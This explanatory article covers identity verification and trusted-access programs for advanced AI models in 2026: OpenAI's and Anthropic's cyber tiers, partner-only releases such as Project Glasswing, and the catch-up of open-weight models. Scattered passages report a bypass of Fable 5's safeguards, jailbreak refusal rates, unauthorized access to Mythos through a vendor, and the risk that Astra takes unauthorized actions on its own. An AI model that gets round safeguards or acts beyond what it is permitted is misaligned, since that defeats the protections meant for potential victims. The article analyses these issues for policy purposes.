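# Identity verification and trusted access to advanced AI models

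## What access gates are and what they are meant to do

An access gate is any requirement that a customer must meet before an AI provider unlocks a model or feature, or relaxes safeguards. The customer may have to photograph a passport, supply a company registration number, describe a research project or sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both run access gates and extended them during 2026, especially for work on computer security.

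Access gates exist because much of what a capable model can do is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code, who may want to repair the code or attack whoever runs it. A provider that refuses all such requests hinders people who fix software, but one that answers them all helps attackers. Information about the people asking can sometimes distinguish between them when their requests are identical.

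### How a customer reaches a model

People reach a model by four main routes. Some use a chat account on a website or in an app. Developers use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model. Each request includes a secret string called an API key, which identifies the account. Large organizations often buy access to the model through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, together with the rest of their computing. Many people use a model inside another company's product, such as a coding tool, without an account with the model's provider. When that company is a verified customer, these people are its downstream users, and the provider may know nothing about them.

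The access route affects what a provider will unlock. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page with an update notice of October 6, 2026, describes a trusted-access program, which gives vetted users capabilities that ordinary customers do not get, or fewer refusals. The program has three tiers, each with its own entry requirements and permitted work. Defense Access covers tasks such as malware analysis, Red Team Access covers authorized break-in tests, and Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids.

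| Route to the model | Tiers on offer | Who gets the access |
|---|---|---|
| Individual chat plans (Pro, Max, Ultra) | Defense | The approved person only |
| Team plans | Defense | Every user on the plan |
| Enterprise plans | All three | Users whom an administrator picks by role |
| Anthropic's own API | All three | Users whom an administrator picks by workspace |
| Most cloud platforms | All three | Cloud accounts that the customer has linked to Anthropic |
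| Amazon Bedrock | For now, only for organizations with a data retention exemption | Cloud accounts that the customer has linked to Anthropic |
| Other companies' products built on Claude | Defense and Red Team | Accounts that the customer links through the platform |

Bedrock is the exception because it does not yet support the human review of automated safety flags that Anthropic requires by default.

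A provider can intervene when a customer opens an account, when the account calls a particular model, when a request arrives, when the answer goes out, and when staff or software later review the records. Even ordinary chat users can face a gate when they open an account. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks them for a government ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services.

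Safeguards operate while a model is handling a request. They consist of the model's trained refusals and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse. Reduced refusals are a setting that applies fewer of these safeguards to an approved user's requests. The setting can be limited to one subject. For example, Anthropic adjusts only its cyber safeguards for members of the program and leaves its biology safeguards in place at every tier.

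Providers know less about customers who reach their models through another company. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI says that when a request comes through a third-party platform, it may know less about who is asking, from what environment and why, and that it may limit its more permissive models there. It still sells through such platforms, and around the start of December 2026 it announced that eligible customers of Amazon's cloud could use GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work. Anthropic does not yet take applications for products whose users can prompt the model themselves.

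Agents add to the distance. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions, with little or no human approval of each step. In February 2026, OpenAI was already describing models that work on their own for hours or days. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern models while they are in use, Ansari (2026) points out that a modest model becomes a powerful agent once somebody embeds it in a loop with tools, memory and outside resources. Part of the agent's ability then lies in software that the provider may never have seen, and the person whose identity the provider checked no longer writes each request.

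### The idea of structured access

The general idea goes back to Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*. AI researchers had been debating which models and code to publish and which to withhold, and Shevlane thought the question too narrow. A developer can also let people use a model without giving them the file, which they could copy and alter. Publishing only part of the information is a poor compromise, he argued, because no amount of information lets users do only good with the model. Researchers at Microsoft tried this with the chatbot DialoGPT. They feared its output would offend, so they released the model without the last piece of code that produces text. Users could not generate text with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

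Shevlane distinguishes use controls, which govern who may use a system, for what, when and how, from modification and reproduction controls, which stop people from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. Use controls can be built into the software or into the procedure for gaining access. For example, a developer who does not want a language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from its training data, or could vet users and turn away anyone who wants it for diagnosis. Access gates are procedural use controls. They depend on the developer keeping the model on its own servers, where it can monitor use, change the rules and cut people off, so they cannot restrict models that anyone can download. Once users have a copy, the developer can no longer monitor them directly, and they may be able to remove the restrictions by retraining the model.

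He also addressed the complaint that structured access concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. He answered that governments or independent bodies could set the standards, and that free distribution lets each user use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. This is a fair point about how a better arrangement might work, but it describes the situation in 2026 less well. In June 2026, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter called the access programs a new power center, in which AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools.

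### Four questions a gate can ask

Programs usually combine several checks in one application, so "verified" can mean different things. It helps to consider each check separately.

Organization verification checks that a business, or a named person behind an account, is who they claim to be. Anthropic asks an individual for a physical government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, and asks an organization for its legal name, address and registration number as well. OpenAI's help page *API Organization Verification* (August 2026 version) states that verification is only one part of eligibility and that some models need a separate review.

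That separate review usually concerns what the applicant plans to do with the access, which a genuine passport doesn't show. Anthropic therefore has applicants describe their security work, and for Red Team Access it also asks for evidence, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, similarly separates the criteria for a legitimate user from the practices for verifying one.

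Some access gates cover how well customers secure their accounts, because a thief who takes over an approved account gets the approval with it. For Defense Access, Anthropic relies on an attestation, a formal statement by the customer that the provider may or may not check. The customer states that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. OpenAI chose a technical requirement for individual members of its security program. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported in July 2026 that the company planned to make them sign in with a passkey protected by a physical device, starting on September 1, 2026.

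Providers can answer the last question, what the customer did with the access, only after granting it, and they need records to do so. They therefore dislike zero data retention in these programs, because it means they do not store a customer's prompts and outputs. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its program except organizations that already have an exemption.

Know your customer (KYC) rules, which regulators first developed for banks, require a bank to identify its customers, understand their business and keep monitoring their activity. A model provider that checks a passport once has completed only the first step. Ansari describes how policy writers proposed extending KYC to firms that rent out computing power for training models, and why it is harder to apply to everyday use of a model. Training customers are large, identifiable and committed to long jobs, whereas everyday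 use consists of many small requests, many of which come from software.

### Four aims, and why they pull apart

Companies usually give more than one reason for a gate. Anthropic says its identity checks are meant to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and meet legal obligations. Across the industry, gates have at least four aims, which have different requirements.

One purpose of access gates is to deter misuse, since people who have given their real names have something to lose. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) applies this idea to biological AI tools. It argues that filters for dangerous content work badly in biology because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new sequence will do. It proposes instead that institutions vouch for their scientists and that users face consequences for misuse. Deterrence requires a true identity and a credible penalty, so it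 does little to deter people whom no court or employer can punish.

A gate can also help investigators trace misuse afterwards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes putting the most capable systems behind hosted interfaces or access agreements, with identity checks, logs and revocation, so that every use is "traceable to an accountable party". Finding the culprit later may be good enough for fraud, but it plainly is not for an engineered pathogen.

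A different aim is to limit how many people hold a capability. The purest form of this is partner-only release, in which the provider makes a model available only to organizations it has chosen or individually approved. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) counts 12 partners and more than 40 other organizations that were given access to secure critical systems. Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry by Design*, call the underlying strategy differential access, meaning that defenders should gain more from the technology than attackers do. Just Security doubts that restriction does more than delay the spread of a capability, since Chinese companies have repeatedly matched US models within months. Lawfare lists drawbacks including slower spread of the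 benefits, less chance for outsiders to check a developer's claims, and a sharp divide between those who have access and those who don't.

Finally, a provider may want to keep out particular parties. OpenAI uses an identity company, Persona, to screen new sign-ups against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Providers also want to keep out competitors, who can train their own models on the answers of a better one. Just Security attributes part of China's catch-up in AI to this technique, called distillation. Sometimes a government decides whom to exclude. In June 2026, Anthropic took two models offline to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from them, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

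A gate that is good at one of these jobs may be useless for another. Sanctions screening stops people on the lists but lets through a first-time criminal. Identity checks with good logs make users traceable but don't limit how many there are. OpenAI, for example, planned in April 2026 to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. A short partner list keeps numbers down, but Just Security reports that at least one unauthorized group reached Mythos through a vendor. A gate's usefulness also depends on how capable the adversary is. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and found a commercial basis for fifteen, but that readiness holds only if the company serving the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

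How much each kind of mistake matters also depends on the provider's aim. A provider can admit an applicant it should refuse (a false acceptance) or refuse one it should admit (a false rejection). A provider that wants to keep a capability rare can tolerate many false rejections, but one that wants to equip defenders fails at that aim each time it turns a defender away.

### From face recognition to security models

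Access gates began well before the current models. In June 2022, Microsoft began requiring new customers of its face recognition services to apply and state their intended use, and gave existing customers a year to get approval. OpenAI introduced organization verification for its API in April 2025. In February 2026 it began a pilot program for security work, and by April Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. Anthropic released Mythos only to partners that same spring. In late June, at the request of the Trump administration, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, which O'Brien describes as part of an unprecedented government vetting of AI products. By October, Anthropic was moving its Mythos partners into the top tier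 of its verification program.

Whoever runs such a scheme, or has to judge one, faces the same tasks in roughly this order:

1. Decide what to restrict, from whom and for how long.
2. Choose the partners, if only a few organizations are to have the model.
3. Check that customers are who they claim to be.
4. Vet what they want the access for, which takes different evidence from a face recognition client, a security tester and a biologist.
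5. Set conditions, watch use and withdraw access from those who break the terms.
6. Establish whether knowing the customer gives any hold over the agents that the customer runs.
7. Protect the identity data that the checks produce.
8. Find out who has lost access, and whether they should have.

AI companies have only a few years' experience with most kinds of access gate. Banks have checked their customers for far longer. Laboratories that make DNA to order also screen requests, and Shevlane cited them as a parallel in 2022.

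## Deciding what to restrict, from whom and for how long

A provider decides on access separately for each capability. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra broadly but reserved the most advanced security work for a small group of testers. The five main options for a capability range from offering it to everyone with safeguards to not releasing it at all.

### Five levels of access

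Offering a capability to everyone with safeguards demands the least of users. They don't have to fill in a form, and people whom no vetting team would think of can benefit. But preventing misuse then depends entirely on the safeguards, which can miss harmful requests and block legitimate ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one attempt in twelve for other safeguards to catch. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) says false alarms could also stop honest users' long-running agent tasks, including work unrelated to security. A provider can also apply stricter safeguards to particular users, as OpenAI does by refusing a wider range of requests from accounts it rates as higher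 risk.

Opening a capability to verified customers makes users more accountable and still works for large numbers of people. Ee and colleagues sketch such a scheme for independent security researchers, who would go through know-your-customer (KYC) checks when they sign up and prove their identity again whenever they use the advanced features. The number of users could be very large. HackerOne, a platform where researchers report software flaws, has over a million registered users, though most are probably inactive or hobbyists. However, verification doesn't rule out bad intentions.

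A provider that vets specialists individually can remove more safeguards because it knows what work they do. OpenAI's Daybreak program for security defenders has a Blue tier, which removes some safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, and a Red tier, which offers a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, the Red model answered 95% of advanced security requests in testing and the Blue version answered 2%, so nearly all the benefit for this kind of work comes from the more strictly vetted Red tier. But vetting takes staff time and slows down the defenders it is meant to help.

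Partner-only release makes sense when a few organizations can protect many others. A company that fixes a widely used operating system, for example, protects everyone who installs the fix. But each partner becomes a more attractive target for thieves, and water utilities, schools and hospitals have to wait for others to pass on the benefits.

A provider may withhold a model altogether if it can't show that the safeguards work, or if the customer isn't the main danger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) said the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI says Astra could cause severe harm if people misused it or if it took unauthorized actions on its own, and checking customers' identities addresses only misuse.

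Ee and colleagues suggest that the owner of a withheld model could still help defenders by running simulated attacks on an organization's systems and sharing the findings with it. The organization would have to give the owner access to sensitive systems, and the organizations that need the service most might be unable to afford it.

### Two proposals for choosing a level

Ee and colleagues group the options into three approaches. Promote Access means spreading a capability widely, for example by publishing the model or subsidizing its use. Manage Access means setting up tiers with different entry requirements. Deny by Default means giving access only to a select few. They present the approaches as a continuum that becomes more restrictive as capability rises, and advise developers to look for ways to help defenders even under the strictest approach.

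The choice depends partly on what the model can do and on the developer's goal. One proposal is to rate the model's cyber skill on a scale from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The scale runs from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. The highest rating in any area counts, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another should be treated as a 5. The developer's goal should be specific. "Reducing flaws in open-source software" could justify admitting almost anybody, whereas catching flaws before release would favor admitting the people who write the software.

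The third is the defender, whom they judge by maturity and criticality. Maturity is the ability to use the tool well and keep it secure, and criticality is how much others depend on the organization. Large software and security companies are high on both, so they come first. Many energy and water operators are critical but immature, and also belong in the priority group, with extra support. Security researchers are usually mature but less critical, so they come next.

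The framework also advises developers to give advanced access only to organizations that meet baseline standards, such as moderate security and a record of resolving incidents, but an operator that badly needs help may not meet them. Giving the tools to the operator's suppliers and security contractors partly solves this problem, but leaves the operator dependent on them.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* sorts AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could use systems for learning, even anonymously. Systems for exploration, meaning research and development, would require registration and identity checks that tighten with capability. Frontier systems would be available only to vetted organizations for vetted purposes. Four ratings determine the tier: the system's capability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where people use it, and a combined rating for its declared purpose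 and demonstrated safety. Each system goes in the highest tier that any of its ratings indicates, so a developer can't move a powerful system to a lower tier by calling it educational.

This rule is simple but blunt. Under the proposal, a system that works for long periods with authority to act on the outside world moves toward the frontier tier even if its capability is modest. Many commercial coding agents now fit that description, so a strict reading would require developers to be vetted for tools they use every day. The proposal also assigns each system a single tier, whereas OpenAI set different terms for different uses of Astra.

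The two proposals differ on who should decide. Ee and colleagues wrote mainly for developers, while the tiered model would have regulators or independent evaluators assign the tiers. Neither proposal has been tested in a trial. The curves in the tiered model are illustrative rather than measured, and Ee and colleagues concede that it is hard to justify or calibrate any particular level of access without detailed threat models.

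### Capability thresholds as triggers

In practice, providers set their own thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets out when a model needs stronger protection. In April 2025, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* reduced the framework to two levels: High, for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for capabilities that could create new ones. Models that reach High must have safeguards.

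In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

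OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains why the company treated the model as having High cyber capability. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that they all required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It tested each skill with one benchmark, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Passing does not prove that a model is High, partly because the simulated networks lack the defenses and monitoring of a well-protected target, but OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule that level out.

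GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, and the score on the benchmark for that skill rose only from 87% to 90% with its successor. This small gain was enough for OpenAI to apply a new policy, and the company began its trusted-access pilot with the newer model. Any threshold on a gradual scale has this effect, because a small change in ability across the threshold brings a larger change in treatment.

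Six months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra might have reached the higher level. Further tests confirmed that it had. In one, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when its well-defended browser opened a web page. OpenAI released Astra broadly two days after confirming the rating, and published its *Safety overview* (2026) with the release.

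| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Cannot rule out High for GPT-5.3-Codex | Pilot of trusted access for security work |
| August 7 | Cannot rule out Critical for Astra | Pause in internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| September 1 | Astra is Critical | Advanced security work for testers only, with Daybreak Blue to follow |
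| September 3 | Astra is still Critical | Broad release with stronger safeguards |

A threshold triggers stronger protection but does not determine who gets access. OpenAI rated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber as High, but it sold Sol to the general public and restricted the Cyber model to vetted defenders. The High level may also stop distinguishing between new models, since OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says the company plans as though each one could reach it. OpenAI writes the definitions, makes the final judgment and can change both. In August, between OpenAI's two announcements about Astra, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

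### Why a gate loses its value

Restricting access to a model is useful only while the people denied access can't get something comparable elsewhere. The main alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. AISI gave both kinds of model the same cyber tasks, looked for the closed model that each open one matched, and compared their release dates.

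Two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from February 2026. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

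The February models that GLM-5.2 matched on the short tasks included GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had treated as High. So about four months after OpenAI began its trusted-access pilot, anyone could download a model with similar results on these tasks. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper to run, at about $46 for a long attempt at a simulated attack, compared with $85 for the closed models it resembled.

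The estimate covers only cyber tasks, so it doesn't show how long a restriction on biology or any other capability would stay useful. It also doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a later test in which another open-weight model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading US models at writing exploits. However, AISI did not tune the open models for its tests and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

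If the same gap applied to Astra, open models would match its cyber skills between January and April 2027. This is an extrapolation, and Astra may be another large jump, but a provider that gates a cyber capability should still plan in months. OpenAI itself considers advanced cyber capability unlikely to stay concentrated. AISI calls the interval preparation time. If defenders use it to find and repair flaws with the restricted model, attackers will have fewer to exploit when open models catch up. The delay achieves much less if few defenders get access. Ee and colleagues therefore recommend regular reviews and admitting more defenders as repairs progress.

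### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose that without a gate, 100 attempts at misuse would succeed over some period, each causing 200,000 dollars of harm. The gate blocks 60 of them, but half of the people it blocks succeed anyway with a substitute, such as an open-weight model. The gate prevents 30 successful attempts and 6 million dollars of harm.

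Suppose also that 10,000 honest users want the capability and the gate keeps out 10% of them, because they are refused or give up on the application. If each user kept out loses work worth $4,000, the total loss is $4 million, and the gate's benefit exceeds it by $2 million. The table shows how the result changes when one input is varied at a time.

| Invented case | Harm prevented (million dollars) | Honest users' loss (million dollars) | Is the gate worth it? |
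|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| Gate stops 45% of misuse, not 60% | 4.5 | 4 | Yes, narrowly |
| 80% of those stopped find a substitute, not 50% | 2.4 | 4 | No |
| Gate keeps out 20% of honest users, not 10% | 6 | 8 | No |
| Each success causes 20 million dollars of harm, not 200,000 | 600 | 4 | Yes, by far |

Harm per success matters most because it can vary by a factor of thousands, while the percentages can't. If one success could start an epidemic, a gate that stops only a few attempts is worthwhile even if it disappoints many customers. With moderate harm, such as ordinary fraud or break-ins, the decision depends on how easily people can find substitutes and how the gate affects honest users. In this example, the gate is no longer worthwhile once more than two thirds of the people it blocks can find a substitute. If that share started at half and rose by five percentage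 points a month, the gate would no longer be worthwhile in the fourth month, even if it checked customers as well as before.

The provider has the most control over how many honest users it keeps out, and it can reduce that number with faster reviews and better evidence. The example probably understates the harm of excluding these users, because it counts only their own losses. If the provider turns away someone who maintains widely used software, flaws may go unfixed in every system that runs it, and attackers with a substitute for the model can exploit them.

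## Releasing a model only to chosen organizations

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the public. Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic argued in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that such skills would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and that defenders should get to the flaws first.

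Anthropic gave chosen organizations access to the model through Project Glasswing. The 12 named participants were Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

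### Who chooses the partners

At first, organizations joined by invitation from Anthropic, which wanted those whose software a great many others depend on. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects of this kind, but the US government became involved first.

In late April, Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", as Axios reported in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). White House staff were also drafting guidance to let federal agencies use Mythos, even though the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March,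 according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If computing power had been short, each new company would have competed with those agencies for it.

The expansion came on June 2 and was larger than the one the White House had opposed. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry and the US government. Many came from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose organizations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Before getting access, each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement did not describe in detail.

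The 100 million figure measures what Ee and colleagues call criticality. Using it makes sense if the provider can serve only a few hundred organizations, but it leaves nearly every smaller organization dependent on its suppliers.

A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, went to the public. On June 12 the government barred foreign nationals from both. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. It had vetted its partners as organizations, which did not establish the citizenship of individual users.

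The order came after researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, reported a way around Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The partners also lost access to Mythos 5, although the reported bypass concerned the public model.

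On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter described in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). DW reported that these were more than 100 US companies and institutions, about half of the roughly 200 firms that had been using Mythos earlier in the month. The approval included their employees who were not US nationals, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic gets US approval to bring back Claude Mythos 5*, so the government was again approving access by organization. The government lifted all the controls on June 30, but Anthropic was still negotiating with it over access for the remaining partners, including those abroad.

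Within three months, a company's private choice of partners had become a joint decision with the government. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through the same process in late June. Government approval brings in people who know about threats that a company can't see. It also exposes defenders to political disputes, and Anthropic had been disputing the military's use of its models with the Pentagon for months.

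Evaluation institutes need access to test whether a model is as dangerous as its developer claims and whether its safeguards work. AISI tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic says was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier security model, to AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At the end of June, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards before broad release.

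### A leak on the first day

A short partner list is meant to keep everyone else from using the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on April 21, reported that a few people in a private online forum had nonetheless been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group still had access two weeks later. The group reportedly had not used the model for attacks.

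Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems and had found no evidence of any effect on its own core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. That statement confirms the investigation, but not the details of the breach or when Anthropic first noticed it. If the account is right, outsiders used the model for two weeks before the public heard about it, and they got in through Anthropic's own supplier, so better vetting of the partners would not have prevented the breach.

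David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen. He thought that even with about 40 companies on the list, thousands of employees probably had access, and that every addition made a leak more likely. That point is hard to dispute, and two months later the list was about four times as long. Lindner also thought China must already have the model, but he inferred this from the forum group's success, which is weak evidence for it.

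### Testing the head start

The argument for a head start depends on defenders repairing important software before attackers get a comparable model. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without adequate safeguards.

In a May 22 update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. But Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. It withheld most details of the flaws because publishing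 them before users have installed a fix would help attackers.

Anthropic had itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 to be real, but only 1,094 to be as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75.

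Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) tracks flaws of every severity. A post on Openwall (2026), a website for open-source security, preserves its figures from May.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |
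| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week in open-source software, and maintainers fixed about 23 a week. The share of reported flaws that had been fixed doubled, but the number without a known fix tripled.

The November counts include flaws found by other Claude models. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic may also miss fixes that maintainers release without an announcement. In May it could fairly say that the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw had barely begun, but by November that period had run out for everything it had reported before August. The count of fixes may also overstate the program's benefit, because a fix protects users only after they install it.

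The delay starts before maintainers hear about a flaw. Reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 to maintainers through that route. It blames limited capacity, though others may already have reported some of the rest. Maintainers are also short of time, and many are volunteers. They were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and in May some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average.

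VulnCheck, a security company, expects other researchers with AI tools to find many of the same flaws independently. It also asks how many of them attackers will find and use before Anthropic reports them, though it has no estimate. The concern follows from the argument for giving defenders a head start, because finding a flaw a year before attackers do doesn't help a defender who hasn't fixed it by then.

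The security writer Bruce Schneier was harsher. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project a fantastic PR move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to take its word for the rest. His claim that Mythos is no better at finding flaws goes further than the evidence he gives. Anthropic concedes that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but claims that Mythos finds subtler ones and is better at exploiting them, and AISI's tests support the claim about exploitation. Schneier's complaint about secrecy is stronger. Anthropic does publish a coded fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check that it hasn't altered the details, but they can't use the fingerprints to judge how serious the unpublished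 findings are.

The head start therefore seems to have worked best where a partner owned the code and employed people to repair it, as Mozilla did. It worked much less well for software that companies everywhere use but volunteers maintain.

### The case for wider access

Nine days after Glasswing began, OpenAI set out a different approach in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). It argued that advanced security tools should reach defenders broadly, with more access for those who earn more trust. Many kinds of organization protect the systems people rely on, and smaller ones often have no security team on duty when somebody discloses a flaw on a Friday night. OpenAI's first list of participants also favored large companies. Of the 17 it named, five were Glasswing launch partners and several others were big banks. Its approach differed more in its next step,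 because it also planned to admit thousands of individuals.

Anthropic's results offer some support for wide access. Claude Security, a tool for businesses that ran on a publicly available model at the time, helped customers patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. By May 22, maintainers had fixed 97 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributes most of the gap to the fact that the businesses were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for a volunteer. The two groups of flaws may also differ in severity. Still, many defenders may benefit more from a weaker model they can use today than from a stronger one they can't access.

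Anthropic does not really dispute this. In June it wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organizations had Mythos that month, at most one-thousandth of that number. Organizations without access became safer when a partner fixed software they used and they installed the update, but their own code and software from suppliers outside the program stayed as exposed as before.

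Wider access would not clear the backlog of unfixed flaws in open-source software. If more people searched the same projects, the same volunteers would get more reports. Wide access helps most when the person who finds a flaw can also fix it. Otherwise, somebody has to pay for the repairs. In August, Anthropic set up a fund of $35 million in usage credits for organizations that help secure open-source software.

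Anthropic also introduced an option between limiting the model to chosen partners and opening it to everyone. On August 21, it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code through Claude Security, and that security companies could build the model into their products. Customers receive a list of flaws or a suggested patch but can't prompt the model, so they have no direct way to ask it for a working attack. This resembles Ee and colleagues' idea that the owner of a withheld model could run the tests and share the findings. The arrangement reaches many more defenders without giving them the model itself, but they can do only what the product's designer allowed for.

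### What triggers a wider release

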